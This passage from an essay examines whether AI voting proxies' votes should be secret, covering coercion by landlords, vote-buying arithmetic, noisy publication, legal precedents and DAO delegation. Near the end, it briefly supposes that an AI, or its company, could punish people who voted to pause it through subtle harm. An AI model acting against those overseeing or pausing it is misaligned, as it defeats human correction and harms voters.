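Rodrigues says that this anonymity guards against coercion and bribery. It would help against a stranger who scans the blockchain for votes to buy. It would also stop small holders from copying the large ones, another of Buterin's concerns. But a member who can inspect her own steward can still give up her anonymity and sell her vote by showing the buyer how the steward voted.

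BeTrueCore, a group with a rival design, replied that people should keep the vote and that AI should have read-only access. This would stop a faulty or hijacked model from casting a bad vote, but it would protect privacy less than it seems to, because a landlord or a provider could still learn what someone thinks by reading alone. BeTrueCore's participants would each spend one to two hours a day making seven decisions. That is 2,555 decisions and 365 to 730 hours a year, about as much time as voting by hand on all 4,500 measures. The design is still theoretical, and the case for it rests partly on a disputed claim that random number generators behaved strangely around events such as 9/11, but the objection to automatic voting doesn't depend on the design or that claim.

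The political scientist who broke their own AI delegate in ten minutes reached a similar view in Free Systems. They recommended using AI as one adviser among several and refused to let the delegate vote unsupervised.

### Testing the shared model on invented voters

The same essay shows that an outsider can learn a lot about a shared model without anyone's private data. Its author instructed a model to follow the principles of ISS, a firm that advises investors on shareholder votes, and ran it on 35 real proposals. The model agreed with ISS's recommendations on more than 90% of them, though with so few proposals the true rate could easily be ten points lower. Small changes to the instructions noticeably affected the agreement. The model's vote on one proposal, which asked Disney for a report on its diversity programmes, changed from no to yes when the author added a section claiming that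 major investors supported the idea.

An auditor could test the model behind a city's proxies in the same way, with invented citizens in place of ISS. She might write 400 preference records, use a published formula to work out how each citizen should vote on a measure, and compare the model's votes with those results. Atkinson and Saproza compared Gemini with such a formula and found a gap of about nine points in support for the AfD. With 400 invented voters, chance would account for only about three points of a gap like that. To look for stereotypes, the auditor could change one fact that shouldn't matter, such as a citizen's age, and count how many votes change.

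Invented voters have more consistent views than real ones. If a language model writes their records, the records will probably resemble the stereotypes that the auditor is trying to detect, and they may be unusually easy for another language model to represent. Real volunteers would give a better test, but they tend to be younger and better educated than the public, and a landlord could order a tenant to volunteer in order to learn how the tenant's proxy votes. The volunteers should therefore use copies of their proxies that cast no votes, and the auditor should publish only totals.

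### Publishing votes with random errors

Neither kind of test shows how the model treated actual voters on election day. Auditors need data from the election itself to check that. One old idea from survey research is to publish each person's answer with a known chance of error.

Suppose an election office flips each vote with probability 1/4 before publishing it. A published yes is three times as likely to come from a yes voter as from a no voter, so an observer who had no idea how someone voted now has odds of 3 to 1. The voter can plausibly say that hers was one of the flipped votes. The errors mostly cancel out in the total. If Y of N published votes are yes, the best estimate of the true number is

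2Y − N/2

If 520,000 of a million votes are really yes, about 510,000 of the published votes will be yes, and the formula turns that back into 520,000. The typical error in the corrected count is 2√(N · ¼ · ¾), or about 866 votes, which is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

The office should use the exact total to decide the election, because the corrected count is typically off by about 87 votes among 10,000 voters. In the vote on the pause, which passed by 5,200 votes to 4,800, using the corrected count would create about a 1% chance of announcing the wrong result. The flipped votes are only for people who want to study the election.

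Flipping the votes doesn't prevent bribery either. If the office publishes the flipped votes by name, a tenant who obeys her landlord appears to have obeyed three times in four, and one who disobeys appears to have obeyed one time in four. The smallest bribe that works on a $40 vote is 40 / (0.75 − 0.25), or $80, not much more than the $67 for a readable proxy.

Publishing several votes on the same issue exposes a voter much more. Suppose ten measures all turn on whether someone favours rent control, and the office decides separately whether to flip each vote. If all ten published votes point the same way, the odds multiply to 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. That happens to only about 6% of voters. An eight-to-two split is more common and still gives odds of 729 to 1.

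More noise can bring the odds back down, but it makes the count less accurate. To hold the odds at 3 to 1 over ten related votes, the office would have to flip each vote with a probability of about 47%, and the typical error in a count of a million would rise from 866 to about 9,100. To hold them at 3 to 1 over all 4,500 votes in a year, the typical error would rise to about four million votes, in an electorate of one million.

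Adding the noise to totals works far better, because the office then adds it once per count instead of once per voter. Suppose auditors want to know how proxies voted in each age group, and the office allows ten such breakdowns a year, so the auditors have to choose them carefully. A typical error of about 13 votes in each published count would keep the odds about any one person's vote no worse than 3 to 1, even for someone who saw all ten breakdowns. The office needs the true counts before it can add noise, and the counting officials could compute them by jointly decrypting only the totals.

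### What the owner can see

None of these methods protects the tenant from someone sitting beside her. An enclave hides her record from the provider's staff, but anyone with her phone and passcode can open the record. With multi-party computation, her landlord can still read the answer on her screen if the servers send it there.

Proofs can make it harder for a proxy's owner to hide her votes. Without them, she might get away with showing a doctored screen to someone who demands to see how she voted. If every vote came with a proof that the approved model had cast it, that person could demand the proof too and check it in seventeen seconds. Song assumes that customers will pass their proofs on to other people, which is reasonable when they want to show that a company cheated them, but a voter's proof would also be a receipt for her vote. The provider should therefore send its proofs to auditors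 and keep them out of the owner's account, or give her only proofs that she could have forged, like the ones that come with her voting credentials.

Her landlord could still ask her to put a question to the proxy while he watched. She could show him a decoy proxy instead, if she had one and maintained it. Otherwise the system could refuse to tell her how the proxy will vote and give her only a score, such as 57 correct answers out of 59. She would then have nothing to show him, but she also couldn't find the two wrong answers. Outside a supervised booth, he can make her show him any answer that she can read and correct.

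## Whether a proxy's vote should be secret

A city could avoid many of these difficulties by publishing every proxy's votes, since there would then be no secret to protect. There is some precedent for this, because people who vote on behalf of others, as an AI proxy does, usually have to vote in public. Members of parliament and most DAO delegates do so.

### Voter or representative

Legislators vote openly because they have power over people who need to be able to judge them. As Lever points out in *Mill and the Secret Ballot* (2007), legislators make binding decisions for everyone else and are few enough to organise easily. An ordinary voter can only accept or reject candidates every few years, and her vote almost never settles the result. Lever concludes that legislators, unlike citizens, owe the public an account of their votes.

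A personal proxy acts for someone else, as a representative does, but it represents one person and casts one vote. Accountability therefore requires only that this person be able to see how it votes. If the tenant's proxy votes against the rent cap by mistake, she is the only one it has misrepresented. Her neighbours may dislike the vote, but they have no better claim to an explanation than if she had cast it herself in a voting booth.

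Publishing a proxy's votes would also reveal the opinions of the one voter it represents, or at least the software's best estimate of them. By contrast, when a member of parliament with 70,000 constituents votes for a rent cap, nobody learns what any one of them thinks.

Some proxies are more like legislators than individual voters. A tenants' group whose public proxy votes for 30,000 people can swing a result, so both its followers and its opponents have good reason to want its voting record. The provider of a million personal proxies also has power, because those proxies all use the same model. The provider should answer publicly for that model, but auditors can test it without seeing how any named person's proxy voted.

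The comparison with a representative may also decide whether a proxy can lawfully vote. In *What happens when voters cede their ballots to AI agents?*, Frazier imagines an American state that lets an AI clone fill in a citizen's ballot, using her tax returns and streaming accounts to work out what she would want. A losing candidate sues, and the developers reply that the clone is indistinguishable from the voter. If they were right, the clone's vote would be her own secret ballot. Frazier thinks the US Constitution allows officials to count only votes that a human has explicitly cast. Britain lets a voter appoint another person to vote for her. That person has to know her choice, but the ballot is secret from everyone else, which seems the right model for software too.

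### The case for open voting

All this assumes that a citizen owes nobody an account of her vote, which John Stuart Mill denied in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). A vote is power over other people, he wrote, and nobody can have a moral right to such power, so the voter holds it in trust. If her vote belonged to her as her house does, nobody could blame her for selling it. Mill concluded that she must vote for the public good, much as a juror must give an honest verdict, and that the public is entitled to watch.

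Mill allowed exceptions. Members of a club could vote in secret on whom to admit, because they were only choosing whom to associate with. He also considered secrecy the lesser evil where the powerful could dictate people's votes, as in the late Roman republic. But he thought England had largely outgrown that danger, since a good tenant was now as valuable to his landlord as the landlord was to him. He worried more about voters' own selfishness. Parliament was less confident that landlords had lost their power over tenants' votes, and it introduced the secret ballot in 1872.

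His more lasting argument is that people think harder when they may have to explain themselves. Brennan and Pettit's 1990 paper *Unveiling the Vote* developed this into a prediction about self-interested voters. If a rent cap would save a tenant $1,000 and her vote has a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the matter, voting for her own interest is worth a cent to her. Habit, a grudge or the pleasure of backing a winner can easily outweigh that, and her wish to look reasonable can too if her friends might find out how she voted. Brennan and Pettit argue that in a society with many different outlooks, the surest way for her to look reasonable is to vote in a way she can defend with reasons other people share.

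Brennan and Pettit proposed a mild form of open voting. Several people would vote at the same time, perhaps with one booth for candidate A's voters and another for candidate B's, so that nobody could be sure of hiding their choice from friends. Officials wouldn't record who voted for whom. Brennan and Pettit wouldn't let anyone opt out, but they accepted that a society with serious intimidation, such as Northern Ireland at the time, would probably need secret voting.

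Engelen and Nys (2013), in *Against the Secret Ballot*, call the secret ballot "second-best at best" but also worry about the harm that shame can do. They would keep the vote itself secret and afterwards select citizens at random, each with about a 1% chance, for a "Justification Day". Those citizens would meet in small groups of strangers, learn how the others had voted, and discuss the reasons.

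### Explanations written by software

An open vote is supposed to make the voter think beforehand, but an owner whose proxy casts 4,500 votes a year won't think about most of them. If a neighbour asks why she opposed longer library hours, she will have to look up the reason in her log. The reason will probably sound fine, because a language model can write a public-spirited defence of almost any vote. Brennan and Pettit knew that a selfish voter could make up a respectable reason, and replied that friends can usually tell. They would find it much harder to tell if the voter hadn't written the reason or even read it before the vote.

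Publicity might do more good if it applied to the preference record. An owner who expected to defend the sentence "I oppose any limit on what landlords may charge" might think harder before writing it. But she would then have to reveal her general political opinions, which is far more than Brennan and Pettit asked of anyone.

Their answers to the danger of bribery also don't apply to proxies. They argued that a party couldn't reward its supporters after an election because nobody would have a record of the votes, but a proxy's log is such a record. They also thought that buying votes in a large electorate would cost too much. If proxies' votes were public, every check would be free and perfect, so in the earlier formula p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 0, and a $40 bribe would be enough to buy a vote that its owner values at $40. In an electorate of a million that splits 52 to 48, a buyer would have to switch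 20,001 votes, which would cost about $800,000. If the owners valued those votes at ten cents each, he would need only about $2,000.

Engelen and Nys's lottery works much better against bribery, at least in an ordinary election. If the landlord learns his tenant's vote only when officials draw her name, he has a 1% chance of checking it, and the smallest bribe that would work rises from $40 to $4,000. With proxies, the result depends on how often officials hold the draw. If they held a 1% draw on every vote, each owner would have to explain herself 45 times a year on average, and an owner who disobeyed on 100 votes would have a 63% chance of having to reveal at least one of them. A single draw each year would protect her better, but each owner would then be drawn about once a century, which would hardly make her read her log more carefully.

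### Who would read the published votes

In *Open Voting in General Elections*, Manin doubts that the public at large would ever scrutinise open votes. Nobody picks strangers at random from millions of records, so the people who look up a voter's record would be her relatives, colleagues and neighbours, who are no less selfish or ignorant than she is. Open voting therefore puts her under the control of her own circle and reduces her freedom without improving her vote.

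AI weakens one part of this argument, because software could read a million logs overnight. But the people most willing to pay for that would be candidates, employers and landlords. Manin expects candidates in particular to use the records to bargain with individual voters, and notes that politicians have more ways to reward or punish people, such as tax audits, than any law could list. He therefore rejects the claim that secrecy turns the vote into private property, since a vote is easiest to use for private gain when other people can see it. He adds that visible behaviour is easier to influence than hidden behaviour, so open voting gives the most influence to those with the most money. Both points apply at least as strongly to proxies.

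The state could also read a public database of every citizen's votes. Vandamme (2017), in *Voting Secrecy and the Right to Justification*, cites historical figures in which incumbents won 92% of elections held by open vote and 76% of those held by secret ballot. The difference doesn't prove that open voting kept them in power, since governments that allow a secret ballot may be less repressive in other ways. Still, it is a reason to be wary of such a database.

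### Privacy in the absence of threats

Vandamme thinks open voting would be best if nobody could ever bribe or threaten voters, because anyone who uses political power owes a justification to the people it affects. Lever disagrees, arguing in *Privacy and Democracy* (2012) that secrecy is part of what it means to be a citizen. Citizens' right to vote doesn't depend on whether others approve of them or their reasons, so they shouldn't have to defend themselves to anyone who asks. Public shaming also falls hardest on people who are poor, shy, unpopular or inarticulate, and is far out of proportion to the harm one mistaken vote can do.

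This argument is stronger for proxies, because their owners could be shamed for votes they don't agree with. A proxy that votes against its owner's views on 5% of measures would publish 225 such votes a year under her name. She could blame the software, but her neighbours probably wouldn't believe her, because anyone could use that excuse for an unpopular vote.

Lever's reply to Mill's idea that the vote is a trust is less convincing if the public is directing a powerful AI. She argues that a trustee normally acts for people who can't act for themselves, and that other voters can. But decisions about such an AI would also affect children, foreigners and people not yet born. In a later paper, *The Democratic Duties of Voters*, Lever accepts that voters have duties to those who can't vote, but denies that voters may hold each other to account. A child in another country has a claim to know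 why a million people voted to let a risky project continue, but it wouldn't help the child to know which of them were tenants in St. John's Apartments.

Vandamme's own proposal could make voters' reasons public without revealing who gave them. The ballot would list possible reasons under each option, and the voter would tick at least one. An example ballot on replacing unemployment benefits with a basic income lists five reasons on each side, plus "another reason". The votes would stay secret, and officials would publish how many people chose each reason. If the basic income won but many voters feared that it would make women more dependent at home, the government could change the policy to address that.

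With proxies, a city could do this thousands of times a year at little extra cost. Each proxy would tick a reason, and officials would decrypt only the totals. The public would gain some information, but Vandamme hoped a list of reasons would nudge voters to think, and owners would miss that nudge if their proxies did the ticking. The totals might also reflect the model's habits rather than the owners' reasons, as probably happened with the Habermolt opinions that began with the same phrase. To check for this, auditors could ask a sample of owners to choose their own reasons before seeing what their proxies chose.

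The city should not publish each anonymous vote together with its reason in the proxy's own words. In *Open data and fair elections are incompatible*, MacIver (2014) gave up on publishing detailed ballots after learning that a vote buyer could recognise ranked ballots by their patterns, as he can with long lists of yes-or-no votes. A written reason can vary in far more ways. The landlord could tell his tenant to have her proxy mention her grandmother's piano, then look for the piano in the published reasons to see how she voted.

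Some theorists have suggested publishing votes only after several years, when a vote buyer would have lost interest. Vandamme rejects this because a hostile government might be in power by then. The delay would protect proxy owners even less, since their opinions on rents or immigration may not have changed much.

### Treaties and constitutions

Elklit and Maley (2019) observe in *Why Ballot Secrecy Still Matters* that international law requires secret elections but doesn't precisely define secrecy. They distinguish three purposes: keeping political beliefs private, discouraging coercion and preventing vote buying. A system can serve one and fail another, so they argue that secrecy can't be placed on a single scale. For example, a decoy that exactly copies the genuine proxy stops a landlord from buying his tenant's vote but reveals her political beliefs to him.

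One of their two examples of a breach is Sweden's 2018 general election, in which voters picked up a party's ballot papers in the polling place, often in view of other people. This arrangement is quite close to the separate booths that Brennan and Pettit had in mind. The papers are now behind a screen, and voters must be alone when they choose them, according to the Swedish Election Authority's *Your vote is secret* (2026). A citizen choosing among public AI proxies would also need to choose in private, because her choice could reveal thousands of votes at once.

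Article 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Mainz and colleagues quote, allows either a secret vote or "equivalent free voting procedures". Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a binding treaty, requires a secret ballot at periodic elections and allows no equivalent. When Switzerland joined the treaty, it made an exception for the local assemblies where citizens vote by raising their hands.

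The UN Human Rights Committee interpreted Article 25 in General Comment 25 (1996). It said that states should protect voters from any pressure to disclose how they voted or intend to vote, and that voters cannot waive this protection. The comment is not itself binding, but it applies well to proxies. A proxy's answer to a test question discloses how its owner probably intends to vote, so a landlord's demand to see it would fall under the rule even if the owner agreed. The Committee also said that help for blind, disabled or illiterate voters should be independent, which would rule out a provider with an interest in the result.

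The Council of Europe's 2017 recommendation on e-voting, also non-binding, is more specific. Voters should be able to verify that the system recorded their votes correctly, but the system must not give them proof they could show to others. It also shouldn't lead them to vote hastily or without confirming their choice. A log that an owner can open at home would probably break the rule about proof, and a proxy that votes without asking its owner is hard to reconcile with the rule about confirmation.

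A stricter European standard puts part of the duty on the voter. The Council of Europe's Venice Commission, quoted in the Carter Center's collection of election standards, says that voters must respect secrecy themselves and that officials should disqualify any ballot whose content has become known. In a polling station, this rule stops people from displaying their ballots. It would be dangerous with proxies, because a husband who knew his wife's password could cancel a year of her votes by posting her log online.

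In 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election, and its result, reliably and without expert knowledge. About two million people had used voting computers in the 2005 federal election. The machines stored votes only electronically, so neither voters nor officials could make these checks, and the court ruled that using them had been unconstitutional. It let the election stand because nobody had shown that the machines had made errors.

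A language model fails this test badly. Nobody can check by ordinary means why it turned a preference record into a yes vote, and a zero-knowledge proof only replaces one thing that most citizens can't check with another. A proxy that used a published formula, with public scores for each measure, would do better because its owner could redo the sum by hand. She would still need to see that the election office had counted her vote, and the coercion-resistant systems described earlier rely on mathematics that few voters understand. The court allowed exceptions for other constitutional interests, including ballot secrecy, but it expected the public to be able to watch the count, as people can when officials tip paper ballots onto a table.

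### Ballot selfies

American law gives more weight to the voter's freedom to speak. In 2014, New Hampshire banned voters from posting pictures of their marked ballots online. One challenger had voted for his dead dog and posted the ballot to protest the candidates. A federal judge struck down the ban, and the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed in 2016 in *Rideout v. Gardner*, as the law blog Double Aspect records. The state couldn't point to a recent case of anyone using such pictures to buy votes, and the court thought it wrong to silence every voter to prevent an unproven problem.

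That autumn, in *Crookston v. Johnson*, the Sixth Circuit instead let Michigan enforce its ban on ballot photographs. Days before the presidential election, it suspended a temporary order that a voter had won against the ban, partly because it was too late to change the rules and partly because the ban might well serve privacy, order and short queues at the polls. It did not finally decide whether the ban was constitutional, and Michigan settled the case in 2019 by letting voters photograph their ballots in the booth.

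Under the reasoning in *Rideout*, a law that simply banned owners from posting their proxies' logs would be vulnerable. But the state would have a better case than New Hampshire had if it had evidence that vote buyers were using logs. A log is also better proof of a vote than a photograph of a ballot.

A state could avoid the dispute by never giving a proxy's owner proof of how it voted. Freedom of speech lets her say how her proxy voted, but it doesn't oblige an election office to certify what she says. If her screen could just as easily show a decoy proxy's log, she could still publish the log or make one up, but her landlord couldn't tell whether it was real. This seems better than punishing owners who share their votes, since some of them will have done so under pressure.

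The political theorists Johnson and Orr propose making both voting and secrecy compulsory, so that nobody could gain by paying people to turn up or stay away. Compulsory voting is a burden for people who have to queue, but a proxy could vote on their behalf and cast a blank vote when they wished to abstain. If every registered citizen's account posted an encrypted vote on every measure, a landlord who ordered a tenant to abstain couldn't tell whether she had obeyed.

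### Three possible rules

| Rule | Who gains | Who is exposed | What a coercer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory secrecy | Tenants, spouses and people with unpopular views | Owners whose proxies make mistakes they can't easily find | Order abstention if he can see who took part, or act on a prediction |
| Privacy by choice | Owners who want to check their proxies at home or campaign on their records | Anyone who can't afford to refuse a request | Ask for the log and treat a refusal as disobedience |
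| Public proxy votes | Researchers, campaigns and the losing side | Everyone, especially dissenters | Check every vote at no cost |

Privacy by choice sounds like the natural compromise, and Lever's view that citizens may tell but needn't tell seems to support it. It works well among friends. But a landlord could exploit it just as he could exploit official slips stating how people voted. Suppose 60 of his 100 tenants voted as he wished. If a share s of the 60 show him their logs and the other tenants say nothing, the chance that a silent tenant voted against him is

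40 / (40 + 60(1 − s))

That is 40% if nobody shows him a log, 57% if half of the 60 do, and 87% if nine in ten do. A law that lets her refuse to show her log doesn't stop him from drawing conclusions from her refusal.

Brennan and Pettit also distrusted optional secrecy, but for the opposite reason. They feared that people would still think it rude to ask how someone had voted. Both fears may be justified. A neighbour might be too polite to ask about the owner's vote while a landlord asked anyway, which would leave her with the least privacy where she needed it most.

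The better version of this rule lets an owner say anything about her votes but gives her no way to prove it. In practice that is compulsory secrecy, and its main drawback is that it makes her proxy harder to check. If she can read her genuine log only in a supervised booth, she might look once a year, and her proxy could repeat the same mistake for months. She could reduce that risk by choosing a simpler proxy that makes fewer surprising decisions, or by letting it vote on fewer issues.

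Compulsory secrecy also has to allow for people who can't reach a booth. Many American states let some voters who have disabilities or are stationed overseas return their ballots over the internet. The Congressional Research Service's *Election Policy Fundamentals* reports that some security experts believe the risk to secrecy can't be fully eliminated. A similar exception for proxies would be reasonable if it stayed small. An official could visit a proxy's housebound owner and read its log with her, as long as the relative who usually helps her waited in another room.

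Making proxies' votes public is the best rule for auditing, but it is worse than the alternatives in almost every other way. Vote totals and tests of the shared model provide most of the same benefit. Votes should be public only when many people have chosen to follow the same proxy, so that they can see how it votes and leave if they disagree.

### Elections, DAOs and a powerful AI

Compulsory secrecy is clearly right for ordinary elections. The questions are few enough for people to vote in a booth, so they can use an AI adviser without creating a log of real votes. Open voting would have little benefit, and treaty law would forbid it in most countries.

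DAOs vary more, so they need to be considered case by case. Hayward does this in *Why Vote in Secret?*, weighing autonomy against accountability separately for absentee voting, union recruitment and company votes. Mill's test for clubs is a useful start. Members who pool money to buy art are mostly choosing what to do together, and outsiders have little claim to know who voted for which painting. A DAO that controls software holding other people's savings has power over outsiders, who have reason to know which members used that power.

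According to Nazirkhanova and colleagues, delegates in the Nouns DAO hold 46.8% of the voting power, ordinary members hold 20.2%, and the treasury controls the rest. A few delegates therefore have about 70% of the power that members can use. Because they resemble legislators, they should vote in public. A small holder's AI steward should vote in private. Kite already lets delegates vote publicly while members delegate privately. But members can prove how they delegated, so their privacy is optional, which would be a poor rule for a DAO whose large holders include members' employers or landlords.

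The cases for public and secret voting are both strongest when the public directs a powerful AI through thousands of votes. If votes are secret and there are no legislators, nobody answers for a bad decision. A million owners could let a dangerous project continue, and each could truthfully say that her vote made no difference. But the company that runs the AI, or the AI itself, would have the most to gain from knowing who had voted to pause it. Unlike a landlord who threatens a lease, a company whose assistant helps someone with her work, her medical questions and her children's homework could make her life slightly worse in ways she would never notice.

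Individuals' votes should therefore be secret, and people with more power should be held accountable. Whoever drafts the measures should publish their reasons. Providers should open their shared models to auditors, and parties, unions and other groups that run public proxies should vote openly.

The city could also compare the open votes with the secret ones. *Open-Secret Voting* (Vermeule, 2015) proposes using both in one procedure, so that a group gets a second opinion from itself. Here the public proxies could first hold a non-binding vote, and personal proxies could then decide the matter in secret. Suppose public proxies with 60% of all followers back one of the AI's projects, but 52% of the same followers then vote in secret to pause it. Either the groups have misread their followers, or people are afraid to oppose the company openly. Officials could look into both possibilities without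 learning how anyone voted.
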